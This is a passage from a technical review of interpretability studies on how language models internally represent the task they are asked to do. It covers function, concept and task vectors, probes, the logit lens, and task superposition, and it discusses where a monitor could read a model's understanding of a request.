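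They copied the activation at that full stop into a prompt that contained a filler token and the query but no instruction. They measured the effect by the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it is the model's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on. In the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion parameters, the best pair of layers raised this score by 0.13 for comparatives, 0.10 for antonyms and 0.02 for animal colours. An answer that rose from far down the list to eighth place would gain about 0.13. So the model gathers some task information before it reaches the query, but one or two copied activations conveyed only a modest part of what the instruction did.

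Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these activations instruction vectors, and argue that copying two layers together has more effect than the sum of copying each alone. If so, a reading from any one layer could understate what the model has represented. Their statistical test is hard to interpret because they ran it on combinations they had picked for having strong effects. Some of these combinations paired a layer with itself, where the claim would require a positive effect to be at least twice its own size, which is impossible.

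They had more success reading the vectors than copying them. For each of eight tasks, they collected 200 rewordings of the instruction, varied in syntax, style and complexity, and trained a linear probe to identify the task from an activation. The probe was right more than 98% of the time. This is the most encouraging result so far for recognizing a task across the many ways people word a request. But eight tasks are few, and some concern quite different subjects, such as animals, metaphors and sarcasm, so a probe could tell those apart by topic alone. Distinguishing the antonym and comparative instructions is a better test, but in a real ambiguous request both candidate tasks come from the same words.

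The probe worked on models before and after instruction training, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that a raw model already builds these representations, while instruction training teaches it to use them. Davidson and colleagues, however, found that function vectors from instruction-trained models substantially improved several raw models, including OLMo 2, which suggests that a raw model can use such a vector but doesn't form a good one by itself. The two results may be compatible, since the probe could pick up information that is present but not in a form later layers can use. Either way, anyone building a reader for instructions should build it on the model people will use.

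The right token to read can also shift. The flying task has two sentences: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." In the smallest OLMo models, more of the influential paths to the answer began at the first full stop than at the second, apparently because the first sentence is already a complete instruction. All eight tasks kept the instruction separate from the query, but ordinary messages often mix the two, so there may be no single token where the instruction ends.

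### The right kind of answer

Before looking inside the models, Bigoulaeva and colleagues checked that the models could follow the instructions. Exact-match accuracy was too strict, because a model that gives a poor antonym may still have understood that it should give one. They therefore added a measure called instructional accuracy, for which another language model judges whether an answer is of the right kind, even if it is wrong, so any colour passes in the colour task.

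Together, the two measures help distinguish a model that misidentified the task from one that lacks the skill to do it. Suppose someone asks for the antonym of "hot". The answer "short" fails the exact match but passes on instructional accuracy, so the model seems to have tried to give a suitable adjective but picked a bad one. The answer "hotter" fails both and looks like an answer to the comparative task.

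However, the judge's criteria are loose. For antonyms it accepts any English adjective in its plain form, so it would pass "warm" even though the model has probably given a synonym. The measure can catch a misidentified task only when the wrong task calls for a different kind of answer. In the question about Meta's operating income, the company total and the segment figure are both dollar amounts, so both would pass.

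Instructional accuracy also measures the task the model performed, because it depends only on the output. It could still be useful for testing internal readings, since researchers could use it to select wrong answers that probably came from doing the wrong task.

### Function vectors change with the format

Davidson and colleagues compared demonstrations with instructions, but demonstrations also come in different formats. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven tasks, which they call concepts: giving a word's antonym, synonym, category, translation, plural or past tense, or the effect of a cause. They presented each task in three formats: open-ended word pairs in English, open-ended word pairs in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of task and format, 1,050 in all,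 and ran them on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

They computed a separate function vector for each prompt, and chose the heads by their causal effect, averaged over all three formats.

The function vectors depended more on the format than on the task. Vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts (cosine similarity close to zero). In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts in the same format had an average similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered all seven tasks. The vector for a multiple-choice antonym prompt was therefore much more similar to the one for a multiple-choice translation prompt than to the one for an open-ended antonym prompt.

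The vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice prompts to ask for a word instead of a letter. The other prompts already asked for a word, so the vectors were probably not just reflecting the kind of token that came next.

Function vectors do contain information about the task. When Opiełka and colleagues looked only at multiple-choice prompts, three attention heads that mattered in every format grouped the prompts by task. But when the same task appeared in an open-ended prompt, those heads produced outputs nearly orthogonal to their multiple-choice outputs. They seem to represent something closer to "antonym in a multiple-choice question" than to "antonym".

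### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that do represent a task in the same way across formats. For each head they measured the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They compared these similarities with an ideal pattern, in which $D_{ik}$ is 1 if prompts $i$ and $k$ show the same task and 0 if they don't. The head's score is

$$s = \rho\big(\cos(v_i, v_k),\; D_{ik}\big),$$

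where $v_i$ is the head's output for prompt $i$ and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all pairs. A head scores well if it gives similar outputs for two antonym prompts in different formats and dissimilar outputs for an antonym prompt and a translation prompt in the same format. This method, which comes from neuroscience, is called representational similarity analysis. The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is a concept vector.

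Concept vectors grouped mainly by task, although some trace of the format remained. Part of this follows from the method, since Opiełka and colleagues picked the heads for exactly this property. What the method didn't guarantee is that these would be different heads from those in the function vectors. This table gives the number of heads that appeared near the top of both rankings:

| Model | In both top 5s | In both top 20s | In both top 50s | In both top 100s |
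|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The separation is clearest among the top-ranked heads, which matter most because the best vectors used between one and five heads. Further down the rankings, the overlap exceeds chance. Two random sets of 100 heads from Llama 3.1 8B would share about 10, but the actual sets share 28.

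The causal test might have been biased towards heads tied to one format, because it restored each head using prompts in the same format. Opiełka and colleagues repeated it on Llama 3.1 70B across formats, for instance recording heads on multiple-choice prompts and restoring them in open-ended ones. The strongest heads still included some of the usual function-vector heads and none of the top concept heads. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 when the researchers moved its output from multiple choice to open-ended English, but by only 0.02 in the other direction.

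### Two tasks in one prompt

Opiełka and colleagues tested how the two kinds of vector affect a model's answer by building prompts that demonstrate two tasks, a setup they call AmbiguousICL. Each prompt has three demonstrations of one task, such as antonyms, followed by two translations from English to French and then a new word. Either task could apply to the new word, and the models tended to translate it. The researchers added a vector for the first task to see whether the answer changed.

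In one example, the new word is "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The next table shows which tokens gained most when Opiełka and colleagues added an antonym vector, depending on which prompts they had extracted it from.

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gains with function vector (points) | Largest gain with concept vector (points) |
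|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts conveyed the idea of an opposite, but it also conveyed the French language. It favoured "su" and "dou", which begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly conveyed punctuation. The concept vector favoured "sweet" whichever prompts it came from.

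This example makes concept vectors look somewhat better than they are. Across tasks, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller effects that held up better when the formats differed. Opiełka and colleagues also chose the strength of the intervention and the number of heads using antonym prompts, so antonyms should be among the most favourable cases for both.

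A Spanish version of the experiment gives better evidence that concept vectors represent the task itself. Its prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish to English. A concept vector extracted from English antonyms made the Spanish antonym more likely, for example "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). It seems that the vector strengthened "give the opposite" and the prompt determined the language.

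But concept vectors had very little effect in prompts with no demonstrations. They could shift the model toward one of two tasks already in the prompt, but unlike function vectors, they could not make it perform a task the prompt didn't contain. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept heads might detect the task and the function heads carry it out, or the concept heads might be a redundant backup. A monitor would be much more reliable in the first case, because an error in detection would then lead to an error in the answer. If the concept heads are only a backup, the reading could be right while the model did something else.

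### How much the stable heads matter

Restoring a head tests whether it alone can bring a task back. A head that fails this test might still be necessary, so it's also worth switching heads off. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) switched heads off in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using sequence puzzles such as AAABAAA, where the next letter is B. They identified concept heads as those whose outputs depended on the abstract pattern rather than on the words, symbols or answer format.

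Switching off the function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than switching off the same number of random heads. For the concept heads, the difference was up to 20.7 points, and it was present in every model. So the stable concept heads do contribute to the answer, at least on these puzzles, though less than the function-vector heads. Pinier and colleagues found these maximum differences when they switched off an eighth of all heads for the function-vector heads and nearly a fifth for the concept heads. That is far more than the handful in a concept vector, so the result is only weak evidence about those few.

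One side experiment is more useful for monitoring. In Llama 3.1 70B, switching off 130 other heads, which mainly attend to repeated symbols, lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. A classifier could still identify the pattern from the later concept heads with 100% accuracy, so someone monitoring those heads would have seen the right pattern even in the runs where the change caused a wrong answer. That reading is correct if the model recognised the pattern and failed to complete it, but a concept reading evidently can't serve as a general alarm for wrong answers.

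### A shared representation in vision-language models

Some evidence points to a more unified representation than these results suggest. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) studied models that accept both images and text. They specified six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through written examples, image examples or an instruction. They then extracted a task vector using Hendel and colleagues' method, which takes a whole activation rather than a sum of selected heads.

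A vector from written examples often worked on an image. In the best model, Idefics2, it gave 51% accuracy, compared with 18% when the same written examples came before the image in the prompt. Vectors from instructions also worked, and averaging them with vectors from examples reduced the number of examples needed. When Luo and colleagues plotted the vectors, those for the same task grouped together, whether they came from text or images.

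This need not contradict Opiełka and colleagues. A whole activation includes contributions from both concept heads and function heads, so it may contain a stable part that a function vector leaves out. Successful transfer is also weaker evidence of similarity than it appears. Opiełka and colleagues had some success moving the output of a function-vector head from multiple-choice to open-ended prompts, even though the function vectors for the two formats were nearly orthogonal. The model's later layers can evidently use a representation from one format in another, even when the two formats' vectors look unrelated in a simple comparison.

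The grouping in Luo and colleagues' plots is more relevant to a monitor, which has to recognise a task rather than transplant it. But high similarity alone would mean little, because vectors for mismatched tasks in their models already had an average similarity of 0.58.

### Choosing a signal to monitor

A monitor might store one function vector for each task, taken from open-ended demonstrations, and compare every new request with the stored set. A multiple-choice antonym question would match none of the vectors, so the monitor would report a misunderstanding when only the layout had changed. Storing a separate set for each format would fix this for prompts that use a single format, since the monitor can tell tasks apart within a format. It would not help much with a message that mixes formats, such as one containing an instruction, two examples and a pasted table.

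Concept vectors would avoid most of these false alarms, but they are less closely linked to what the model does. If the function heads represented translation while the concept heads still represented antonyms, a monitor that read only the concept heads would miss the error. Reading both seems more sensible, because the concept heads would show which task the model has recognised, the function heads would help predict the answer, and a disagreement between them would be a reason to check with the user. None of these experiments tested such a comparison.

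It is also unknown whether a concept vector learned from lists of antonyms would appear when someone simply asks for the opposite of a word, which is the most important case for a monitor of ordinary requests. Davidson and colleagues tested instructions but did not look for concept heads. Opiełka and colleagues found concept heads, but all three of their formats used demonstrations, as did Pinier and colleagues' puzzles.

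## Task information that can be decoded and task information that is used

Concept heads might represent one task while function heads carry out another, and the same risk applies to any reading of a model's internal representations. Premise 3 is that the signal researchers read is the one that drives the output.

Task information can be decoded at a given point in a model if a probe can recover the task from the activation there, on prompts it wasn't trained on. The information is used if changing that activation changes the task the model performs. A probe can rely on anything that separates the tasks, such as differences in vocabulary, even if later layers don't use it.

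As with attention heads, inserting an activation tests whether it is enough to set the task, and scrambling it tests whether the model needs it. The two tests can give different results. If five demonstrations all convey the same task, the model may not need any particular one. A successful insertion shows that later layers can respond to a vector in that position, but not that they did so in the ordinary run.

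### Readable at every token, movable from one

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, by four researchers at Google DeepMind, compared the task information that can be decoded at each token with the task information that is used. Each prompt listed examples, such as "Q: true A: false", of one of 14 simple tasks. The main models were Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Examples for every task contained the same five format tokens: "Q", the colon after it, a line break, "A", and the colon before the answer.

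Linear probes identified the task almost perfectly at all five tokens once the prompt contained a complete example. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may have helped, but accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that used the same words.

The researchers then copied each token's activation into the matching position in a prompt with no examples, searching for the best layer separately for each token. Copying the activation of the colon before the answer worked reasonably well for 12 of the 14 tasks, and generally better when the original prompt contained more examples. Copying the activations of the other four tokens restored almost no performance on most tasks. A few of the apparent successes with those tokens probably came from tasks where the answer sometimes matches the first word of the query.

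A probe doesn't reveal this difference. When the researchers trained one on "Q", "A" and the line break, it still identified every single-answer task perfectly at the final colon. A monitor using that probe would give the same confident label at a token that apparently can't set the task as at one that can.

The two exceptions among the 14 tasks were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. Even after 32 examples, the copied vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with the examples themselves. Counting may depend on intermediate results spread over several tokens and layers. Overwriting an activation might also erase a running count. But function vectors, which are added to the activation instead, also worked poorly on these tasks in Qwen3 models.

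When a request has several parts, a reading taken just before the answer may describe only the first thing the model is about to do. In one set of prompts, each part of the answer required a different operation, so that "upper, Greece, artists" became "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector from the colon just before the answer usually enabled only the first part. Later parts seemed to depend on representations that formed at the commas. Copying the activation from the matching comma gave the right next answer 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, while copying the colon's activation to the same position almost never did.

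### A perfect probe and no transfer

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports an even larger gap between the task information that can be decoded and the task information that is used in Llama 3.2 3B. The prompts contained five demonstrations of one of eight tasks, in a format like "In: cat Out: CAT". From the fourth layer on, a simple classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the final demonstration. But replacing that activation with an average from another task's prompts never made the model switch tasks at any of the 28 layers. Setting it to zero at layer 14 did not hurt performance either.

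The perfect score is less surprising given that the last token of a demonstration is part of its answer. The eight tasks produce answers such as a capitalised word, a digit or "positive", so the form of the answer reveals much of the task.

The model did switch tasks when Cheng and Zhang replaced the activations of all the demonstrated answers at once. In their main example, the demonstrations showed words written twice, and the replacement activations came from prompts that showed words in capitals. At layer 8, the model produced capitals in 94% of 50 trials, or 96% when they also replaced the demonstrated inputs. Replacing only the inputs had no effect. Across three favourable pairs of tasks, replacing all of the roughly 19 answer tokens worked 90% of the time on average, replacing ten worked 10% of the time, and replacing seven worked 1% of the time.

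Most pairs of tasks scored much lower. Cheng and Zhang report a mean of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs, but the entries in their full results table average about 12%. Seven pairs reached 50% or more, all among four tasks: capitalising a word, writing it twice, counting its letters and doubling a number. At least one of these successes is hard to interpret. Activations for capitalising transferred perfectly into prompts about doubling numbers, but numbers have no capital form, so a model that just repeated the number would presumably have passed.

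Cheng and Zhang conclude that the answer tokens carry a template for the output more than an abstract task. Adding a full stop after each capitalised word blocked transfer between two otherwise identical tasks. The template can't be completely literal, though, because sentiment labels transferred almost perfectly between "positive/negative" and "good/bad". They also argue that transfer requires the same number of output tokens, but elsewhere they found that token counts did not predict it. The safer conclusion is that task information in these positions depends heavily on format, as function vectors do.

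### Which token each study changed

Hendel and colleagues moved a task by copying one activation. Cheng and Zhang changed different tokens, often in different kinds of prompt, so their failures don't necessarily contradict that result.

| Study | Token overwritten | Prompt that received the activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | Last token before the answer | Query only | Kept about 80–90% of accuracy with demonstrations |
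| Hendel and colleagues | Last token before the answer | Demonstrations of another task | 77–95% accuracy on the injected task |
| *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* | Last token before the answer | Query only | Worked on 12 of 14 tasks |
| *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* | Other format tokens | Query only | Almost no effect on most tasks |
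| Cheng and Zhang | End of the last demonstration, or start of the query | Five demonstrations of another task | 0% transfer |
| Cheng and Zhang | All demonstrated answers | Five demonstrations of another task | 0–100%, depending on the pair |

A vector inserted at the last token can affect the answer directly. Cheng and Zhang made their single changes earlier in the prompt and never overwrote the final "Out:". When they overwrote the end of the last demonstration, information from the four other demonstrations could still reach the final "Out:".

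The competing demonstrations probably matter less than the choice of token. Hendel and colleagues' conflict test also left demonstrations of another task in the prompt, and the model still performed the injected task most of the time. The results at the other format tokens also suggest this, because those activations failed to transfer the task even to prompts with no demonstrations. However, the studies used different models and tasks, so overwriting the final "Out:" in Cheng and Zhang's prompts would test this more directly.

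Another of their results could mislead someone choosing which token to read. Adding noise to the first token of the query in layers 0 to 14 lowered accuracy by 53% to 100%, and they conclude that the model needs this position to identify the task. But that token is also part of the word the model has to transform, so adding noise to it would ruin the answer even if the model had identified the task correctly.

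### Detecting a task and executing it

If the demonstrated answers hold task information early in the prompt and the last token holds it just before the answer, something must connect the two. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for that connection in Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often respond to something recognisable, such as text in a particular language.

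Passing a task vector through the autoencoder produced mostly irrelevant features. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore used that result as a starting point and adjusted the weights $\theta$ on the features to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures how badly the model does the task when the weighted features are added to a prompt without demonstrations. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. In tests on several models, this removed 50% to 80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect.

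The researchers call some of the remaining features task-execution features. About 90% of their activation in demonstration prompts fell on the arrow before an answer. They also activate in ordinary text. In "hot and cold", for example, a feature for antonyms activates on "and", before the second word appears. Adding one of these features to a prompt without demonstrations usually helped with only one task. The translation tasks were an exception, because they shared a general translation feature and needed another feature to specify the language. A monitor that read only the shared feature could detect that the model was about to translate, but not into which language.

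Other features, which they call task-detection features, activate earlier in the prompt, where a demonstration completes the task. When the researchers disabled these, the execution features stopped working too. An earlier reading can predict the output only if what it measures affects later computation, as it did here. This also partly supports Opiełka and colleagues' suggestion that concept heads detect a task and function heads carry it out, although nobody has shown that the detection features come from concept heads.

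The optimisation selects features that improve performance, so we would expect them to be able to steer the model. Their concentration on the arrow is better evidence because the procedure did not select for it.

### Steering when the logit lens finds nothing

Information can also seem to be used without being decodable. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a decoder called the logit lens. The logit lens passes a mid-layer activation through the model's own output step to see which words it favours:

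$$\hat y_\ell = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U .$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. Nadaf uses "function vector" to mean the average activation at the last token of prompts with demonstrations, minus the same average for prompts without them, rather than the sum of a few heads' outputs.

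Nadaf counted steering as successful if more than 10% of answers were correct after adding the vector. The lens succeeded if the right answer was among its top ten words for more than 10% of queries at some layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both succeeded in 58, steering alone in 10, the lens alone in 3 and neither in 1. For capital cities on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering reached 88% accuracy while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

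A small neural network probe, which can find patterns that the lens misses, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had worked. Nadaf compared each probe with a control copy trained on shuffled labels. When the task was to name an object's colour, the real probe had the right colour in its top ten more than 80% of the time, but the control did at least as well because there are so few colours to choose from.

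Both decoders were used to look for the answer, though, not the task. The activations may still encode that the model should name a capital, even when "Paris" can't be decoded from them. The prompts also stated the task explicitly, as in "The capital of France is", so a probe for task identity might well have succeeded where the lens failed.

The size of the gap is also questionable. After steering on the capitals task, the answer still appeared in the lens output at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. This is odd, because the lens output at the last layer should match the model's own next-token prediction. A difference in scoring probably explains part of the discrepancy. Steering was scored as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token, so "The city of Paris" would count as correct only under the steering score.

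The result is still a good reason not to rely on the logit lens alone to read a task. For some vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy, the lens's top words included fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Steering also worked best in relatively early layers, on average around layer 6 for capitals on the 32-layer Llama model, while answers usually became readable through the lens only from layer 22 onward.

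Nadaf also tested whether the vectors worked across different wordings. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and Nadaf tried vectors from each template on the other seven. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms was 74% whether or not the template changed. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83% to 66%.

This result is more encouraging for premise 2 than the results on function vectors in multiple-choice prompts, but it comes from an easier test. Every template names the task, and the answer comes next. Because Nadaf subtracted the average for prompts that already named the task, the vector may partly convey how to answer (for example, immediately and in one word) rather than which task to do. Trying each vector on prompts for other tasks would help distinguish these two effects.

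After controlling for the task, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in how well one template's vector worked in the other's prompts. So even if a monitor finds that a vector is similar to a stored one, the two may not have the same effect.

### Robots that encode an instruction but do not follow it

A robot model can visibly do the wrong task even when the right one can be decoded from its internal representations. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Robot training data often pair a scene with the same target object every time, so a model can learn to respond to the scene and ignore the instruction. To test for this, they kept the scene fixed and asked for another object within reach, such as the barbecue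 sauce instead of the tomato sauce. In simulation, the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in only 0.5% to 13%.

In both models Jiang and colleagues probed, linear probes recovered the requested object almost perfectly from the activations at the instruction tokens. But those tokens include the object's name, so the probes may be detecting little more than the wording of the instruction. A monitor that relied on these probes would report that the robot had the right target in nearly every failed trial.

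The wording of the instructions affected what the robots did, even though it rarely determined which object they chose. For one of the models, replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered success on the original task from 98% to 65%.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, looked for the instruction in the image tokens instead, where it has to select one object over another. They compared a robot model that did not follow changed instructions with a version they had trained to follow them. They used a linear probe to classify whether an image patch belonged to the requested object or a different one. Averaged over layers and components, the probe's accuracy was 51.5% in the original model, barely above chance, and 77.5% in the retrained one, so probing the image tokens revealed a failure that was not visible at the instruction tokens.

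They also tested whether the weak signal in the original model could affect its behaviour. Suppose the robot habitually picks object B and the user asks for A. Let $\Delta_A$ be A's activation minus B's under the instruction to pick A, and $\Delta_B$ the same difference under the instruction to pick B. The scene is identical in both cases, so

$$I = \frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{2}$$

cancels whatever doesn't depend on the instruction, including the objects' appearance and the robot's habitual preference. Adding $32I$ to the activations for the requested object raised success from 3.8% to 53.0%, without retraining the model.

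The signal apparently favoured the right object but was too weak to overcome the habit. On a set of test scenes, the instruction signal had an average size of 3.4, compared with 26.1 for the part of the difference that stayed the same under both instructions. That part also includes the objects' appearance, so the ratio does not measure the habit alone. Because a 32-fold increase is far outside normal operation, the experiment shows that later layers can act on the signal, but not how much they relied on it at its normal strength.

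In another experiment, Ji and colleagues added a training loss that made the requested object easier to decode from the image tokens. The loss also made one model much more likely to act on that information, raising its success at following changed instructions from 5.1% to 65.1%. Yang and colleagues had used a similar approach to make task vectors readable in small models.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents can show a similar separation. Probes could recover relevant facts about the agents' situation from their activations, but this alone did not explain why the agents acted suboptimally. Changing the agents' written reasoning strongly affected which action they preferred, even when the change was a single suggested action. Their preferences usually settled about halfway through the reasoning, so a reading taken at the end of the user's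 message might come before the decision.

### Where a monitor should look

For a short request, the evidence favours reading the activation at the last token before the answer, in a middle layer. Replacing that activation can change which task the model performs, and the execution features are also concentrated there. The best layer varies between models and tasks, so the developer should find it by inserting vectors and measuring the effect. Probe accuracy is a poor guide because a probe can be perfectly accurate where changing the activation has no effect.

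This reading can miss tasks that don't condense into one vector, which may include counting. It can also miss the later parts of a longer request. For "Translate this email and list the deadlines", the monitor would need to take a second reading when the model started on the deadlines. If the model reasons in writing first, the monitor would also have to take readings during the reasoning.

Reading earlier tokens gives more warning. In prompts with demonstrations, the demonstrated answers can reveal the task from early layers on, and Cheng and Zhang's replacements had the most effect about 30% of the way through the network. A reading at that depth would miss anything that goes wrong later. Probing the words of an instruction is riskier, because the probe can succeed by detecting what the user wrote without showing what the model will do with it.

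A logit lens on the late layers reads activations closer to the output, but it shows the answer more readily than the task. For the question about Meta's operating income, it might show the beginning of the segment figure. It would not show whether the model had interpreted the question as being about the segment or had copied the wrong row while looking for the company total.

Reading the task representation at both an earlier token and the last one could help locate a mistake. If the earlier reading indicated the company total and the last one the segment, the model probably identified the right task and then switched. If both indicated the segment, the model had probably misidentified the task by the earlier token. Both readings could still mispredict the output if a stronger signal elsewhere outweighed them, as the robots' habits did, so a developer would need to check how strongly changing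 each representation affects the answer before relying on it.

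## How uncertainty between tasks appears inside a model

Suppose a prompt contains the demonstrations "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh", followed by "i →". The answer is "iii" if the rule is to add two copies of the letter, and "ii" if the rule is to double the number of letters. More two-letter demonstrations wouldn't show which rule is meant, because both rules turn two letters into four. A three-letter demonstration would, because adding gives "vvv → vvvvv" and doubling gives "vvv → vvvvvv". According to premise 4, a model that gives weight to both rules should look different inside from one that has settled on either.

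Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* They built five kinds of prompt in which every demonstration but one fits two rules. The remaining demonstration shows which rule applies, but only alongside the others, since "vvv → vvvvvv" alone could mean either doubling or adding three. They fine-tuned six models on such prompts and tested whether standard methods could identify the decisive demonstration from its influence on the model's correct answers. Erasing each demonstration in turn generally worked best, as one would expect when the answer depends on a particular demonstration, but no method worked consistently across tasks and models.

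### The update an ideal learner would make

Bayes' rule gives the weight a learner should put on each rule. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.7 for rule A (adding) and 0.3 for rule B (doubling). Suppose also that 5% of demonstrations contain a mistake, and that a mistake always takes the form of the other rule's answer. The learner then sees a demonstration $e$, "vvv → vvvvvv", which fits only B:

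$$P(A\mid e)=\frac{0.7\times 0.05}{0.7\times 0.05+0.3\times 0.95}=\frac{0.035}{0.320}\approx 0.11.$$

One demonstration has changed rule A from likely to unlikely, and a second of the same kind would lower its probability to about 0.006. A demonstration that fits both rules is equally probable under each, so it leaves the probability of A at 0.7, and even a hundred of them wouldn't change that. Monitoring therefore can't rely on a long prompt to resolve the model's uncertainty about the task.

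The same update is simpler in terms of odds. If $n_A$ demonstrations fit only A and $n_B$ fit only B, then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}+(n_A-n_B)\log 19,$$

where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. As decisive demonstrations for one rule accumulate, its probability follows an S-shaped curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports such a curve in the behaviour of language models. It also treats steering as a change in the starting probabilities. In the formula above, steering would add a constant, and a constant of $\log 19$ would cancel one decisive demonstration. Near the steep part of the curve, a small change in either the context or the steering can switch the model's behaviour abruptly.

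### AmbiBench

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) compared people and the models of the time with an ideal learner. In its benchmark, AmbiBench, a learner labels sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" with X or Y. The label might depend on whether the sentence mentions an animal or on whether it mentions an outdoor place.

With one example of each label and no description of the feature, people and many of the models were correct about half the time. But people scored 100% when the label depended on whether the sentence contained a "not", presumably because they found that feature especially noticeable or, in Bayesian terms, started with a strong prior for it.

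In the main experiment, learners guessed the label of each of 20 sentences and saw the correct label after every guess. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did better than the people Tamkin and colleagues recruited online, but all the models did considerably worse than the ideal learner. If the two features vary independently and evenly, each example after the first has an even chance of separating them, so only one series in sixteen is still ambiguous after five examples. Errors late in a series therefore mean the learner had enough evidence but didn't use it properly.

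The ideal learner in this comparison is a little too weak because it guesses at random until the examples identify the task. A Bayesian learner could already answer any query for which both remaining tasks give the same answer, so the true gap is probably wider than reported.

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, davinci, on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, and it then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning davinci on unambiguous versions of the same prompts did not improve its performance, so the ability to weigh candidate tasks depends partly on training on ambiguous examples.

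### Several tasks at once

The probabilities a model gives to possible answers can show how much weight it gave to a task it did not perform, which accuracy can't. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) looked at these probabilities in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, using prompts that mixed 20 demonstrations of each of several tasks in random order. One prompt contained sums with answers in digits or in English, French or Spanish words. When the next item was "91 + 83 →", Llama 3 70B gave a probability of 0.52 to "174" and between 0.11 and 0.22 to each of the three written-out answers.

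Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition, and describe it with a rough formula:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})\approx\sum_{t}P(\text{output}\mid t,\text{prompt})\,P(t\mid\text{prompt}).$$

The last factor is the weight the model gives to task $t$. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B all gave noticeable weight to at least two tasks in each of four sets, but the weights often differed from the even mix in the prompt. GPT-3.5 gave much more weight to naming a country's capital than to naming its continent or writing its name in uppercase. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones matched the proportions in the prompt more closely.

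A model can divide its probability between two tasks without having seen mixed prompts in training. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on prompts that each showed a single task, such as copying the second or the sixth character of a string. When they gave it a prompt with equal numbers of demonstrations for those two tasks, it split its probability about equally between the two answers.

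Xiong and colleagues also extracted task vectors from Llama 3 8B, using Hendel and colleagues' method. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, roughly in proportion to the mix. Their plots show only two dimensions, chosen because they separated the tasks well, so vectors from mixed prompts could also differ in ways the plots don't show.

To test whether an intermediate vector causes superposition, they made one artificially:

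$$V_\lambda=\lambda V_A+(1-\lambda)V_B .$$

Injecting $V_\lambda$, a blend of two vectors, into a prompt without demonstrations produced superposition, with the model giving weight to both tasks. But it didn't fully reproduce the model's behavior on real mixed prompts. Irrelevant answers received more probability, and the balance between the two tasks followed $\lambda$ less regularly.

The split is also brief. After writing its first token, the model tends to continue with only one task, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. The user then sees an answer that looks as certain as any other. A monitor would need to check for a split before the answer begins.

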